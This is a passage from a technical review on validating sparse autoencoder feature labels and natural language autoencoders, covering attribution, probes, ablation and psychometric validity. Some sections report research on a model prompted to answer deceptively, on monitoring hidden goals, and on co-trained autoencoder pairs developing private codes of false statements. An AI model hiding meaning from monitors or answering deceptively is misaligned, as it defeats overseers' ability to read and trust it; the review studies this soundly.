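Data identify a quantity if only one value of it is compatible with them. Guo and colleagues show with two prompts how activation data can fail to identify the attribution. In a simplified version, the model's state has two entries, $a$ and $b$. One prompt produces the state (0, 0) and an output of 0, and the other produces (1, 0) and an output of 1. Any function of the form

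$$F(a, b) = a + t\,b$$

fits both prompts perfectly, whatever the number $t$, because $b$ is zero in both. Now suppose that a researcher steers by adding 0.1 to $b$. The output rises by 0.5 if $t$ is 5 and falls by 0.5 if $t$ is −5. The prompts can't tell the researcher which will happen, because they never vary $b$.

Guo and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the average edit moves the activations partly in a direction that the prompts don't cover. Every correlation, rank test or regression on the data then gives the same result for models in which the edit has completely different effects. Assuming that the output changes smoothly doesn't rule out any of these models, because the added term $t\,b$ is as smooth as a function can be.

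A set of $n$ prompts can cover at most $n - 1$ directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, while the residual stream at a single token has between 768 and 4,096 entries in the models they studied. For the median steering edit, more than 99.9% of its length lay outside the directions that a group covered. This figure depends heavily on the groups being small. A large and varied collection of text could in principle cover every direction, in which case the proof would no longer apply.

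### Where a regression goes wrong

When features tend to occur together, we can misjudge their effects from activation data, even with a large collection of text. As an extreme case, suppose $a$ and $b$ are equal on every prompt and the output is simply $b$. A regression of the output on $a$ predicts that adding 1 to $a$ will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0 because the model uses only $b$. Something similar can happen in an SAE when several features that activate together share one concept.

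Guo and colleagues call such a regression a probe, and they split the gap between its prediction and the attribution into three errors. The first comes from curvature, because the probe fits a single straight line while the model's response may be steeper or flatter at the activations it has. The second arises when the prompts vary several things at once but the intervention changes only one, or changes tokens that the probe doesn't use. The third affects ablation, which removes more on some prompts than on others, and the model may be unusually sensitive on the prompts where it removes more.

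They give a small example of each. In the first and last rows below, the two values of $x$ are equally common, and the final column shows the average change in output from the whole edit.

| Source of error | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved response | $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Things that vary together | $a$ and $b$, always equal | $b$ | add 1 to $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
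| Uneven edits | $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe happens to match the effect of the full ablation exactly, while the attribution is twice the true effect. Attribution can differ from the true effect of a large edit, so it also needs to be checked against real interventions.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and took measurements on 1,755 others. They used a probe to predict the log-probability of the correct answer from how much of a feature's decoder direction was present at the prompt's last token. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted to all of a task's prompts would mostly pick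 up differences between answers and lengths.

The attribution of a steering edit was, in the median, 2.8% to 4.6% of the effect predicted by the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficient can't explain ratios this low. When Guo and colleagues simulated data in which the two quantities differed only by noise, the typical ratio was between 6.7% and 22.6%.

The attribution matched the effect of very small steering steps almost perfectly, as expected, because a gradient describes small changes. These steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. When the step was as large as the feature's highest activation, the attribution still had the right sign for at least 93% of features in every model. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the attribution by more than half for features that a statistical importance method had selected.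 A gradient therefore can't replace a steering test at the strength someone intends to use.

For ablations of single features, gradients predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. This comparison makes the probe look worse than it is, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, the only one it reads. Its score can therefore fall well below the 50% expected from random guessing. In a separate breakdown, the signs of the probe and the attribution agreed in 217 (66%) of the 331 cases where both values were non-negligible. Averaging the probe's input over all tokens in the prompt removed most of the zero predictions, but the probe's sign still differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases.

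The choice of statistic also affected which features the researchers selected. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient. Attribution's advantage over the importance method could be due to chance.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of .349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The importance method had selected 39 features for this task, but ablating the top-ranked one raised the probability only to .353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd changed the activations about a quarter as much but raised the probability to .403. That feature had been making the correct answer less likely, although the method had selected it as important for naming languages. Gradients closely predicted both changes in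 probability. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that admitted only cases where selection by attribution had done better, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### What carries over to labels

Guo and colleagues studied statistics for choosing features, not natural-language labels, so their percentages don't estimate how often labels are wrong. The argument about missing evidence applies even more strongly to labels, because their statistics use the model's outputs along with its activations, while the usual labelling pipeline uses no outputs.

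An explainer can still guess a feature's effect correctly, although the activation data can't show whether the guess is right. The explainer has learned how texts usually continue, and a feature that helps the model predict text will often promote words related to the passages where it is active. This may be why some labels written from activating text pass output tests.

Attribution doesn't supply a label either. It measures a feature's effect on an output chosen beforehand, such as the probability of "Turkish". It is useful for testing a label that already predicts which words the feature promotes.

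### A probe for truth

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones along a direction in the activations of Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They then ranked SAE features in two ways, by how closely a feature's decoder direction matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would produce fewer than one.

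Ablating 16 features that appeared in both rankings changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it for 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

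Activation data were useful in this experiment. The most effective set of 16 features, chosen by combining the probe's direction with how active each feature was, changed 17.6% of answers, while the top features by gradient alone changed only 5.4%. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by gradient without considering how active they were, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. The attribution of an ablation accounts for activity because it multiplies the gradient by the amount removed. The results also come from one layer of one model on one task, so the failure of the probe's direction may not be general.

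Ablating these features in one run changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Someone who had labelled the features "deception" would have expected ablation to make the answers more accurate. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not the statement is true.

### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state what must be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. They recommend that researchers say in the abstract whether they are making such a claim and name the method that supports it. They also want researchers to list the method's assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

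Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. Their two coders also found none in a larger set of 30. The ten were a small, hand-picked sample, and the coders saw only abstracts and basic details for the 30, so they were very unlikely to find such a section even if a paper had one. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not researchers state them.

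The assumptions Lin and Liu list for SAE features include that the SAE finds the units the model uses and that these units can't be divided further. They cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, which is evidence against a single correct set of units. Some claims about a feature's effect on outputs don't need such a set. For example, it can be true that adding a feature's direction makes the model write about war even if another SAE divides the layer differently. Claiming that the model wrote about war because of this feature needs more support, including evidence that the effect comes from the feature and not from something that usually accompanies it.

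### Four causes of disagreement

When a label passes an input test but fails an output test, or the reverse, there are four main possibilities:

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | A new label for the same feature passes both tests |
| The feature has two different sides | One description keeps passing input tests on new text and a different one keeps passing output tests, but neither passes both |
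| The model barely uses the feature | The input description holds up, but changing the feature within its natural range has almost no effect on the output or on later layers |
| The test is faulty | The test also misses an effect that is known to exist, or its result depends on the judge or on details of the intervention |

It makes sense to check the test first, for example on a feature with a well-established effect, because the other diagnoses depend on it.

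Trying to rewrite a label may show whether the label is bad or the feature's inputs and effects really differ. For example, a feature might be labeled "European cities" because its top passages happen to be about Paris and Rome, even though steering with it makes the model write about Tokyo and Lima. If the feature also activates on passages about Tokyo and Lima, "capital cities" may fit both its inputs and its effects, which would mean the original label was too narrow. No single rewritten label fits the feature that activates on business competition and promotes "war", so an accurate label has to describe its inputs and effects separately.

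Liu and Deng use a feature's weights to predict which tokens should activate it. They multiply its encoder vector by the embeddings of all tokens and compare the resulting list with the tokens that its decoder promotes. If both lists are coherent but different, the feature probably responds to one concept and promotes another. The comparison is less informative for Gemma 2, where the lists are similar because the encoder and decoder vectors are aligned and the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Researchers also need separate experiments for the two lists, since ablation tests what the decoder adds but not what the encoder detects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* points out that a decoder direction can match a concept perfectly even when the encoder fails to activate in the concept's presence.

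A feature can also seem unused because its effect depends on the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found that few features have one consistent effect, so a feature's average effect may be close to zero even when its effects on individual prompts are large. Researchers should therefore measure the size of the effect on each prompt, including changes in attention, before averaging.

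Even if ablating a feature has only a small effect on every prompt, the model may still use the information the feature represents. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that activate on only one vocabulary item, which leaves little doubt about their input labels. Ablating such a feature lowered the logit of its token in 178 of the 208 layer conditions they tested. But with SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues describe these features as locally redundant, in contrast to those from Gemma Scope. If ablating such a feature together with similar ones has a much larger effect than ablating random sets of the same size, the model uses the information but doesn't depend on that one feature.

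## Which evidence should decide whether a label is valid

Good tests can show whether a label's input claim and output claim are true, but not which of them must be true for the label to be valid. One could judge a label only by the feature's effects, only by its inputs, or by both, or let the choice depend on what the label is for. Each position has defenders, though few hold it without qualification.

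### Effects decide

One argument has two premises. The first is that a label should state what a feature means within the model, and the second is that this meaning is the feature's causal role, the part it plays in producing the output. If both are true, a label is valid only if it describes that role correctly, and a good fit with activating text is merely evidence that it does.

Huang and colleagues come close to the view that only effects on outputs count as evidence, because they treat a label as a claim that a neuron mediates a concept. They argue that tests on inputs show only that a neuron encodes a concept, and the model may never use what the neuron encodes. If a model doesn't use what its "years" neurons encode, editing them won't change how it handles years. But Huang and colleagues also test labels on inputs, so they don't treat effects as the only evidence.

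A more detailed argument comes from a debate about natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA consists of two adapted copies of a language model, one that turns an activation vector into a short text and one that turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the original vector as closely as possible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, and the company's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents it as a way of turning "Claude's thoughts into text". An NLA describes the model's whole state at one token, not a single feature, but its texts raise the same question of which evidence should decide whether they are valid.

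Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction doesn't show that the text explains the activation. They count an explanation as faithful only if the state plays the role in producing the output that the explanation gives it. Suppose that, according to the text, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may be able to rebuild the vector from those words alone. If so, deleting the part about bad news would leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt vector.

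Other results support the distinction. Chalnev, who developed the same kind of system independently, found that its texts could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the system's two halves work together, not that the descriptions are good. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took texts from a public NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims, each in turn, with false ones. The original texts scored .84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but replacing a claim noticeably changed the score for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because when the activations did encode a topic, a similar check detected it only 28% of the time.

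Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use steering as well as reconstruction to test the NLA's text. In one case, the text indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt a vector from each version of the text and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word identified a state that affects the output, but point out that the evidence for this came from the steering, not the reconstruction score.

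They are right about the score. Their more worrying point is that there may be no independent check where people most want one, such as for a model's hidden goals. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a partial substitute by testing NLAs on facts that researchers know but the model is unlikely to state. One test uses English essays by writers from nine native-language groups and checks whether the NLA can recover each writer's native language.

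Interventions have limits too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover their song. Sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution. Ablating an attention head in a language model can instead understate the head's contribution, because later components partly compensate. Šekrst and Geld describe a similar difficulty with an experiment in which editing an NLA's text from "rewarded" to "penalized" changed a model's choices. The edited state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain output, any of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

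Hu and colleagues' remedy is to state the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect and what should stay the same. This is a good defense of the effects-only view, but it weakens the claim that inputs don't matter, because a prediction about when an effect appears is partly a prediction about inputs.

### Inputs decide

On the opposite view, a label states what a feature represents, and a feature represents whatever reliably activates it. The label is then valid if it separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, regardless of what effect, if any, the feature has on later layers.

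Paulo and colleagues apply this standard in most of their tests because they want a label to work as a classifier of the contexts that activate a feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations), except that nobody knows in advance which property each one reads. Both sources also consider outputs. Paulo and colleagues describe some features by their effects, and *Steering LLMs?* assigns detection to the encoder and generation to the decoder.

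Hu and colleagues' main objection to this kind of evidence is that information can be present without being used. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. The label "object category" would be accurate for all of this activity but misleading as an account of how people decide.

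Evidence from inputs is enough to validate a label if people read the label only as a description of which inputs activate the feature, not of how the model uses it. On that reading, "active on text about deception" can be a valid label. "The model is considering deception" is not, because testing which text activates a feature doesn't show what the model does with it.

Inputs may also fail to settle what a feature represents. Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state active on Dallas, Houston and El Paso could stand for Texas, for these three cities or for large cities in the southern United States. Text about Atlanta or a small Texan town would help tell these apart, and so would an intervention. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced its "Texas" feature with one for California, the answer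 changed from Austin to Sacramento. We would expect this if the model uses the feature to represent a state, but not if the feature only marks large cities.

### Both sides are needed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues agree that a feature's causal role determines its concept, but they take that role to include both how inputs activate the feature and how its activation changes the output. A label that omits either part therefore describes the feature incompletely.

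Describing both a feature's inputs and its effects on outputs avoids choosing between two true descriptions, but it may still miss what happens between the inputs and the outputs. Huang and colleagues give the example of two neurons that could both be labeled "numerical values". One in the first layer might detect a number, while one in a middle layer might compare two numbers. Describing what activates the middle-layer neuron and what it promotes doesn't necessarily explain the comparison.

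Requiring a label to pass both tests also discards useful information. Someone who sees only that a label failed can't tell whether to distrust it for monitoring or for steering. An obvious fix is to score the label's claims about inputs and outputs separately, and to require both only for a complete description. A label could then be incomplete even though all its claims are true.

### The use decides

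The argument for letting a label's use decide which evidence counts is that we can judge accuracy only against a definite claim. Explanations are often ambiguous about what they claim, and their purpose resolves the ambiguity. A label used for monitoring therefore needs to be right about the feature's inputs, while one used for steering needs to be right about the feature's effects on outputs. Messick and Kane similarly tie validity to use, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly agree, saying that labels for steering should focus on outputs.

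*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) develops this argument about explanations that mark which parts of an input led to a prediction. It rewrites eight measures of faithfulness in a common form and shows that the measures differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results.

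Two of these measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives the review "Not a dull minute, superb" a .95 probability of being positive. The probabilities below are invented:

| Word marked as important | Probability with only this word | Probability without this word |
|---|---|---|
| superb | .94 | .90 |
| not | .30 | .60 |

The two measures rank the words differently, but neither ranking is wrong because they test different things. A sufficiency measure tests whether a word is enough for the prediction, and it ranks "superb" higher because that word alone nearly preserves the prediction. "Not" ranks higher on a comprehensiveness measure, which tests whether the prediction depends on a word, because deleting "not" changes the prediction more.

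Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, while neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method from researchers at Wells Fargo splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

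The notice may be an acceptable way to divide responsibility and still do a poor job of helping people correct errors. The same problem arises with features, because if two of them affect the output only together, ablating either one removes the whole effect.

A label's intended use determines which claim to test, but researchers can't make a false claim about steering true by choosing a use that suits their label. Shanklin and colleagues also require reasons for the choice. In the lending case, they find good reasons to compare rejected applicants with people who only just qualified, but no decisive reason for any one treatment of joint effects. So the use doesn't always determine which test is right. Choosing a test by use is also difficult in practice, because websites such as Neuronpedia publish the same label for every purpose, and the person who wrote it may not know how others will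 use it.

### One construct or two?

Input and output scores seem to have little relation. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation, and Arad and colleagues found that most features are high on one score and near zero on the other, or low on both. A psychologist could read this as failed convergence, meaning that two tests of the same thing disagree and at least one is bad. Alternatively, the tests may measure different things, in which case their scores need not agree.

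Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement between measures. People may have rival concepts, they may make one general requirement precise in different ways, or they may use different indicators of one fixed quantity. The measures should converge only in the last case. Shanklin and colleagues place their own eight measures in the second case, because all of them check a claim about the input against the model's output. Feature labels fit there less easily, because an input test checks a label against activations, while an output test checks it against what the model writes. People who favour different tests may therefore disagree about which facts a label has to match.

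The existing correlations can't decide between one construct and two. Paulo and colleagues compared scores for different labels, and Arad and colleagues' scores involve no written labels at all. A better study would give the same labels to two input tests and two output tests, with different language models as judges. Suppose that the quality of the label accounts for 40% of the variation in every score, the habits of the judge for 20%, and random error for the rest. The expected correlations would be:

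| Scores compared | One construct | Two unrelated constructs | Two constructs that correlate .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input tests, different judges | .40 | .40 | .40 |
| Two output tests, different judges | .40 | .40 | .40 |
| Input and output test, different judges | .40 | .00 | .20 |
| Input and output test, same judge | .60 | .20 | .40 |

If input and output tests measure the same construct, an input test should agree with an output test as well as it agrees with another input test. If they measure two constructs, tests of the same kind should agree clearly better than tests of different kinds. A low correlation between input and output scores is not enough to show that there are two constructs, because the tests could be noisy. For example, if the input score has a reliability of .18 and the output score .50, the observed correlation can be at most √(.18 × .50) = .30, so an observed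 correlation of .15 would imply a true one of .50.

The study should also compare several labels for the same feature. Otherwise, features whose inputs and effects on outputs are both easy to describe could produce a correlation, even if a good input label were no more likely than a bad one to describe the output.

Even a high correlation between input and output test scores wouldn't make the two claims identical. Text causes the activation, which then affects the output, so on Borsboom and colleagues' causal view the tests concern different steps in this process. That favours treating what they measure as two constructs. One could still combine them into an overall score, as a school combines marks in mathematics and French, but the parts of such a score needn't correlate. Researchers can use the correlation to judge how safely an input test, which is easier to run, can replace an output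 test.

### A shared judge

The last row of the table shows how a shared judge can create false agreement. A language model might give higher scores to concrete labels, or to labels in its own style, whichever test it is marking. Two unrelated constructs would then appear to correlate at .20. Two constructs that correlate at .50 would appear to correlate at .40, the same correlation that a single construct would produce with different judges.

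Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using a different language model for each of their two tests, though one of these models also wrote most of the labels.

Such agreement can extend to false statements when two models train together. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes in which the true content was known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed private codes, meaning false statements in the first model's text that the second model relied on to rebuild the vector. Dingeto then replaced the second model with one that had never seen the first model's texts. The rate at which reconstruction depended on the coded statements fell from between .53 and .89 to between .08 and .23, but reconstruction still depended on the true statements. The effect would probably be weaker with an ordinary judge, which doesn't train together with the model that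 writes the labels, but replacing the judge can still show which agreement remains.

### The positions on three difficult cases

The positions lead to different conclusions about a feature that detects chess but has no visible effect, a feature that makes the model decline questions only when set to an unnatural strength, and the feature that promotes "war" in business contexts.

| What decides | Detects chess, no visible effect | Steers only at unnatural strength | Business competition and "war" |
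|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | "chess" is invalid | "declines to answer" is invalid for normal behaviour | "war" is valid |
| Inputs | "chess" is valid | the steering result is irrelevant | "business competition" is valid |
| Both | "chess" is incomplete | the label must state the strength | the label needs both parts |
| Use | "chess" is valid for monitoring the topic | "declines to answer" is valid for steering at that strength | the valid label depends on the task |

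The chess feature is a problem for the effects-only view, because its label would be invalid under that view even though it may predict the activations perfectly. The verdict could also change if researchers found a second feature that compensates for the first, even though the first feature would be the same. Whether an effect is visible also depends on what researchers look for. When Arad and colleagues steered with their "primary" feature at medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with text about a teacher who was responsible for teaching a woman's son. They count this as no steering effect, but the mention of a teacher could be a weak effect related to "primary school".

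Che and Li's unknown-name feature is a real example of the second case, since it had almost no effect on refusals within its natural range. Input evidence alone can't show whether the feature is safe to steer with, and effect evidence alone leaves open whether the label should describe what the feature normally does or what a researcher can make it do. It is best to let the label's intended use decide, because an engineer who steers the feature beyond its natural range and a researcher who explains an ordinary refusal need different claims.

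In the third case, each short label is true of only one side, either the feature's inputs or its effects on outputs. People can choose the part they need for a particular use only if the label keeps the two parts separate. That is a good reason to keep Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two-sided description, even if no single use requires all of it.

### Is a sentence the right format?

Because so many labels are vague, Huang and colleagues doubt that natural language is a good medium for them. People can resolve vagueness by asking each other what they meant, but a stored label doesn't allow that. Researchers could restrict labels to a more precise kind of English, but readers would then need training to understand them. If readers need training anyway, Huang and colleagues suggest, a programming language might be a better choice.

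This argument is strong for features that respond to dates or spelling, because a short program could identify exactly which text should activate them. It is weaker for a label such as "desperation", because any program that recognised desperation would probably be another language model, and the set of texts it picked out would be just as hard to describe.

Writing a label in formal notation also doesn't establish what it claims. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of numerical importance scores can be read as predicting how the output will change, ranking the inputs, or selecting the most important ones. A label written as a program that returns "true" for every text about business competition would be just as ambiguous unless its author stated whether it predicts when the feature is active or what the model will write.

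## Criteria that combine several kinds of evidence

No single test covers everything a label can imply about a feature, so a criterion for valid labels has to combine several tests. Existing proposals differ in which tests they require and in what they take a label to imply.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

In their October 2026 survey of SAE research, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence separately for each kind of claim:

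| Kind of claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a label describes | a label based only on chosen passages where the feature is active | correct predictions of activation on new positive and negative passages | success on hard negatives and counterexamples, and against similar features |
| Prediction or diagnosis | a correlation in the training data | good predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | predictions that carry over to other data, with checks for confounding and leaked data |
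| Mechanistic role | features that are active together, or an intervention without adequate controls | a targeted intervention with the predicted effect | matched changes in meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| Task control | a few selected successes | improvement over a baseline, with side effects assessed | comparison with other ways of choosing features and steering, plus tests of robustness and persistence |

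A typical label on a public website starts in the weak column of the first row. A good detection score against random passages moves it to the middle column. Its evidence for a mechanistic role can remain weak, since the rows are independent. Lamsiyah and colleagues also want researchers to choose controls that suit the claim instead of following a fixed checklist. For example, a label about grammar should still hold when the vocabulary changes, but a label about one word need not.

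The last column of the first row requires comparisons with similar features because one description can fit many features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by McCann showing that a description that predicts one feature's activations may also fit unrelated features.

The table has no obvious row for a label that describes an output effect, such as "promotes 'war'". The first row covers only activation, although the survey's text also allows descriptions of effects. The third row requires more evidence than this label needs, because a feature can reliably promote "war" without anyone knowing which pathway the model normally uses.

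### Mechanistic Validity

Mechanistic Validity is a website with criteria for judging claims that a part of a model performs a particular computation. Its home page lists no authors, there seems to be no accompanying paper, and it was last updated in May 2026. Its pages are also inconsistent about the order of its verdicts, so it is best treated as a draft. It is relevant here because it applies psychometric theory to a model's internals. *The Five Validity Types*, one of its pages, traces the framework partly to Cronbach and Meehl and to Campbell and Fiske.

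The framework has five verdicts, and the page that defines them lists the minimum evidence for each:

| Verdict | What it requires beyond the previous one |
|---|---|
| Proposed | a defined claim, a testable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | an ablation that changes the behaviour more than ablating random components of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | sufficiency, specificity, replication and a reliable measure |
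| Triangulated | agreement between methods that rest on different assumptions |
| Validated | a complete account within a stated scope, including a new quantitative prediction that came true |

The project's case study of SAE features places them, as a class, between the first two verdicts. It finds three main gaps. It is unclear whether a different method or another training run would find the same features, and researchers rarely rule out competing labels. For instance, a feature labelled "deception" might instead respond to formal language with negations, and testing it on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases could help distinguish the two. The case study also sketches a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but only the comparison between training runs has any data.

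The case study is right that checking a label against the passages it came from is circular. But testing it on withheld passages isn't, and some researchers do use hard negatives. The case study's low verdict also applies to the claim that features are real units of the model's computation, which is a much stronger claim than that a feature is active on Arabic script.

A second problem is the rule that a verdict can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence behind it. Applied to a whole label, this rule would reject an accurate description of a feature's inputs because nobody had tested the feature's effects. The rule makes sense for a claim about a mechanism, since excellent steering results can't make up for an unreliable measurement. For labels, it works better if each part gets its own verdict.

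### Sorting features before labelling them

A forum post from June 2026, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, proposes first sorting features into four groups. Input features are best described by the text at and before the token where they are most active, and output features by the text that follows. Cross features need both kinds of text, and obscure features are hard to describe even with both.

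The sorting uses a similarity score. A small model converts a stretch of text from each of a feature's $k$ top passages into a vector $\mathbf{e}_a$, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$R = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a<b}\cos(\mathbf{e}_a, \mathbf{e}_b)$$

If the score is high for the text before the peak or for the text after it, a method that takes little compute writes the label. If the score is high only for the two stretches together, a stronger language model writes it. A person handles all other features.

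The author has not tested this protocol. It grew out of an experiment on 40 features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, which compared ordinary labels with labels written from the texts of a natural language autoencoder. Both kinds scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. The author partly blames an inadequate data split, in which the explainer saw only the top five passages and the test used the next ten. One feature got a label about the print-on-demand site Redbubble, which its top three passages discussed, but the fourth passage was apparently from a honey seller's website and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. With so few features and such low scores, the experiment can't show which labelling method is better or support the four groups.

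The output half of the sorting also has a basic flaw, because it uses what people wrote after the token that activated the feature, not what the feature makes the model write. Two features with the same activations and opposite decoder directions would get the same score. A copying feature would probably be put in the obscure group, since neither the words before its activating tokens nor those after them have a common theme. The score could still be a quick way to decide which kind of label to try first.

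### How well do random features score?

Any pass mark depends on how well features would score without being learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near random values. One version fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value, and another fixed the encoder vectors. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its starting point at .8 or above.

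In the label test, GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each of 200 features and judged it on 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. Average accuracy was .90 for an ordinary SAE and .88 for the soft-frozen version. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above .70. In a test of how well one feature can identify a concept such as sentiment, a fixed random decoder matched the ordinary SAE at .70. On RAVEL's test of editing facts, the ordinary SAE scored .72 to .74 at the higher activity levels, the version with a fixed decoder scored .57 to .62, and the soft-frozen version scored up to .78.

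These results are less damaging to SAEs than the headline claim that random baselines match trained SAEs suggests. The closest match comes from the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of .8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of .6 to any one direction at right angles to the start, because .8² + .6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a similarity of about .02, so the soft-frozen SAE had plenty of room to learn. The fully fixed versions did clearly worse at editing facts and at reconstruction, where they explained about .60 of the variance, compared with .85 for the ordinary SAE.

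Still, a label accuracy near .90 can't show that an SAE found the units the model uses. A separate experiment used artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE types tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues, who applied SAEs to language models with random weights and in several settings got label scores similar to those for trained models.

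Another reason to compare high RAVEL scores with a baseline is that they may come from searching over many features. The test trains a mask that chooses which of 73,728 features to transfer between prompts, and training may find a combination that works even if the features' directions are poor. Lin and Liu give the same warning about interchange tests that search for an alignment.

A label can still describe a partly random feature's inputs correctly, as "kindness" does if the feature is active on expressions of kindness. But a decoder direction fixed at random may have no effect related to kindness. The comparison also used random negatives, which are easy to reject. Harder tests might separate the SAEs better, as Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores did for ordinary features and features from an SAE with random weights.

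### Stability across training runs

If two SAEs differ only in their random starting values, one might hope that they learn the same features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this by pairing each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the total similarity of their decoder directions is as high as possible. The score is the average similarity of the pairs. Suppose each SAE has two features, with these similarities:

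| | Second SAE, feature 1 | Second SAE, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First SAE, feature 1** | .90 | .30 |
| **First SAE, feature 2** | .40 | .70 |

The best pairing uses .90 and .70, so the score is .80. Song and colleagues found roughly the same score for TopK SAEs on real activations, but they chose the training settings that gave the most stable features, so .80 is closer to what is achievable than to what is typical. They cite an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose in which as few as 30% of features overlapped between runs, so stability depends heavily on the type of SAE and how researchers train it.

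Their average also covers large differences between features. In a TopK SAE with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M, the average similarity across runs was .51 for the rarest features and .96 for the most common ones. Features for deception or policy violations may well be among the rare ones. Song and colleagues themselves warn that a stability standard could lead people to overlook rare but important features.

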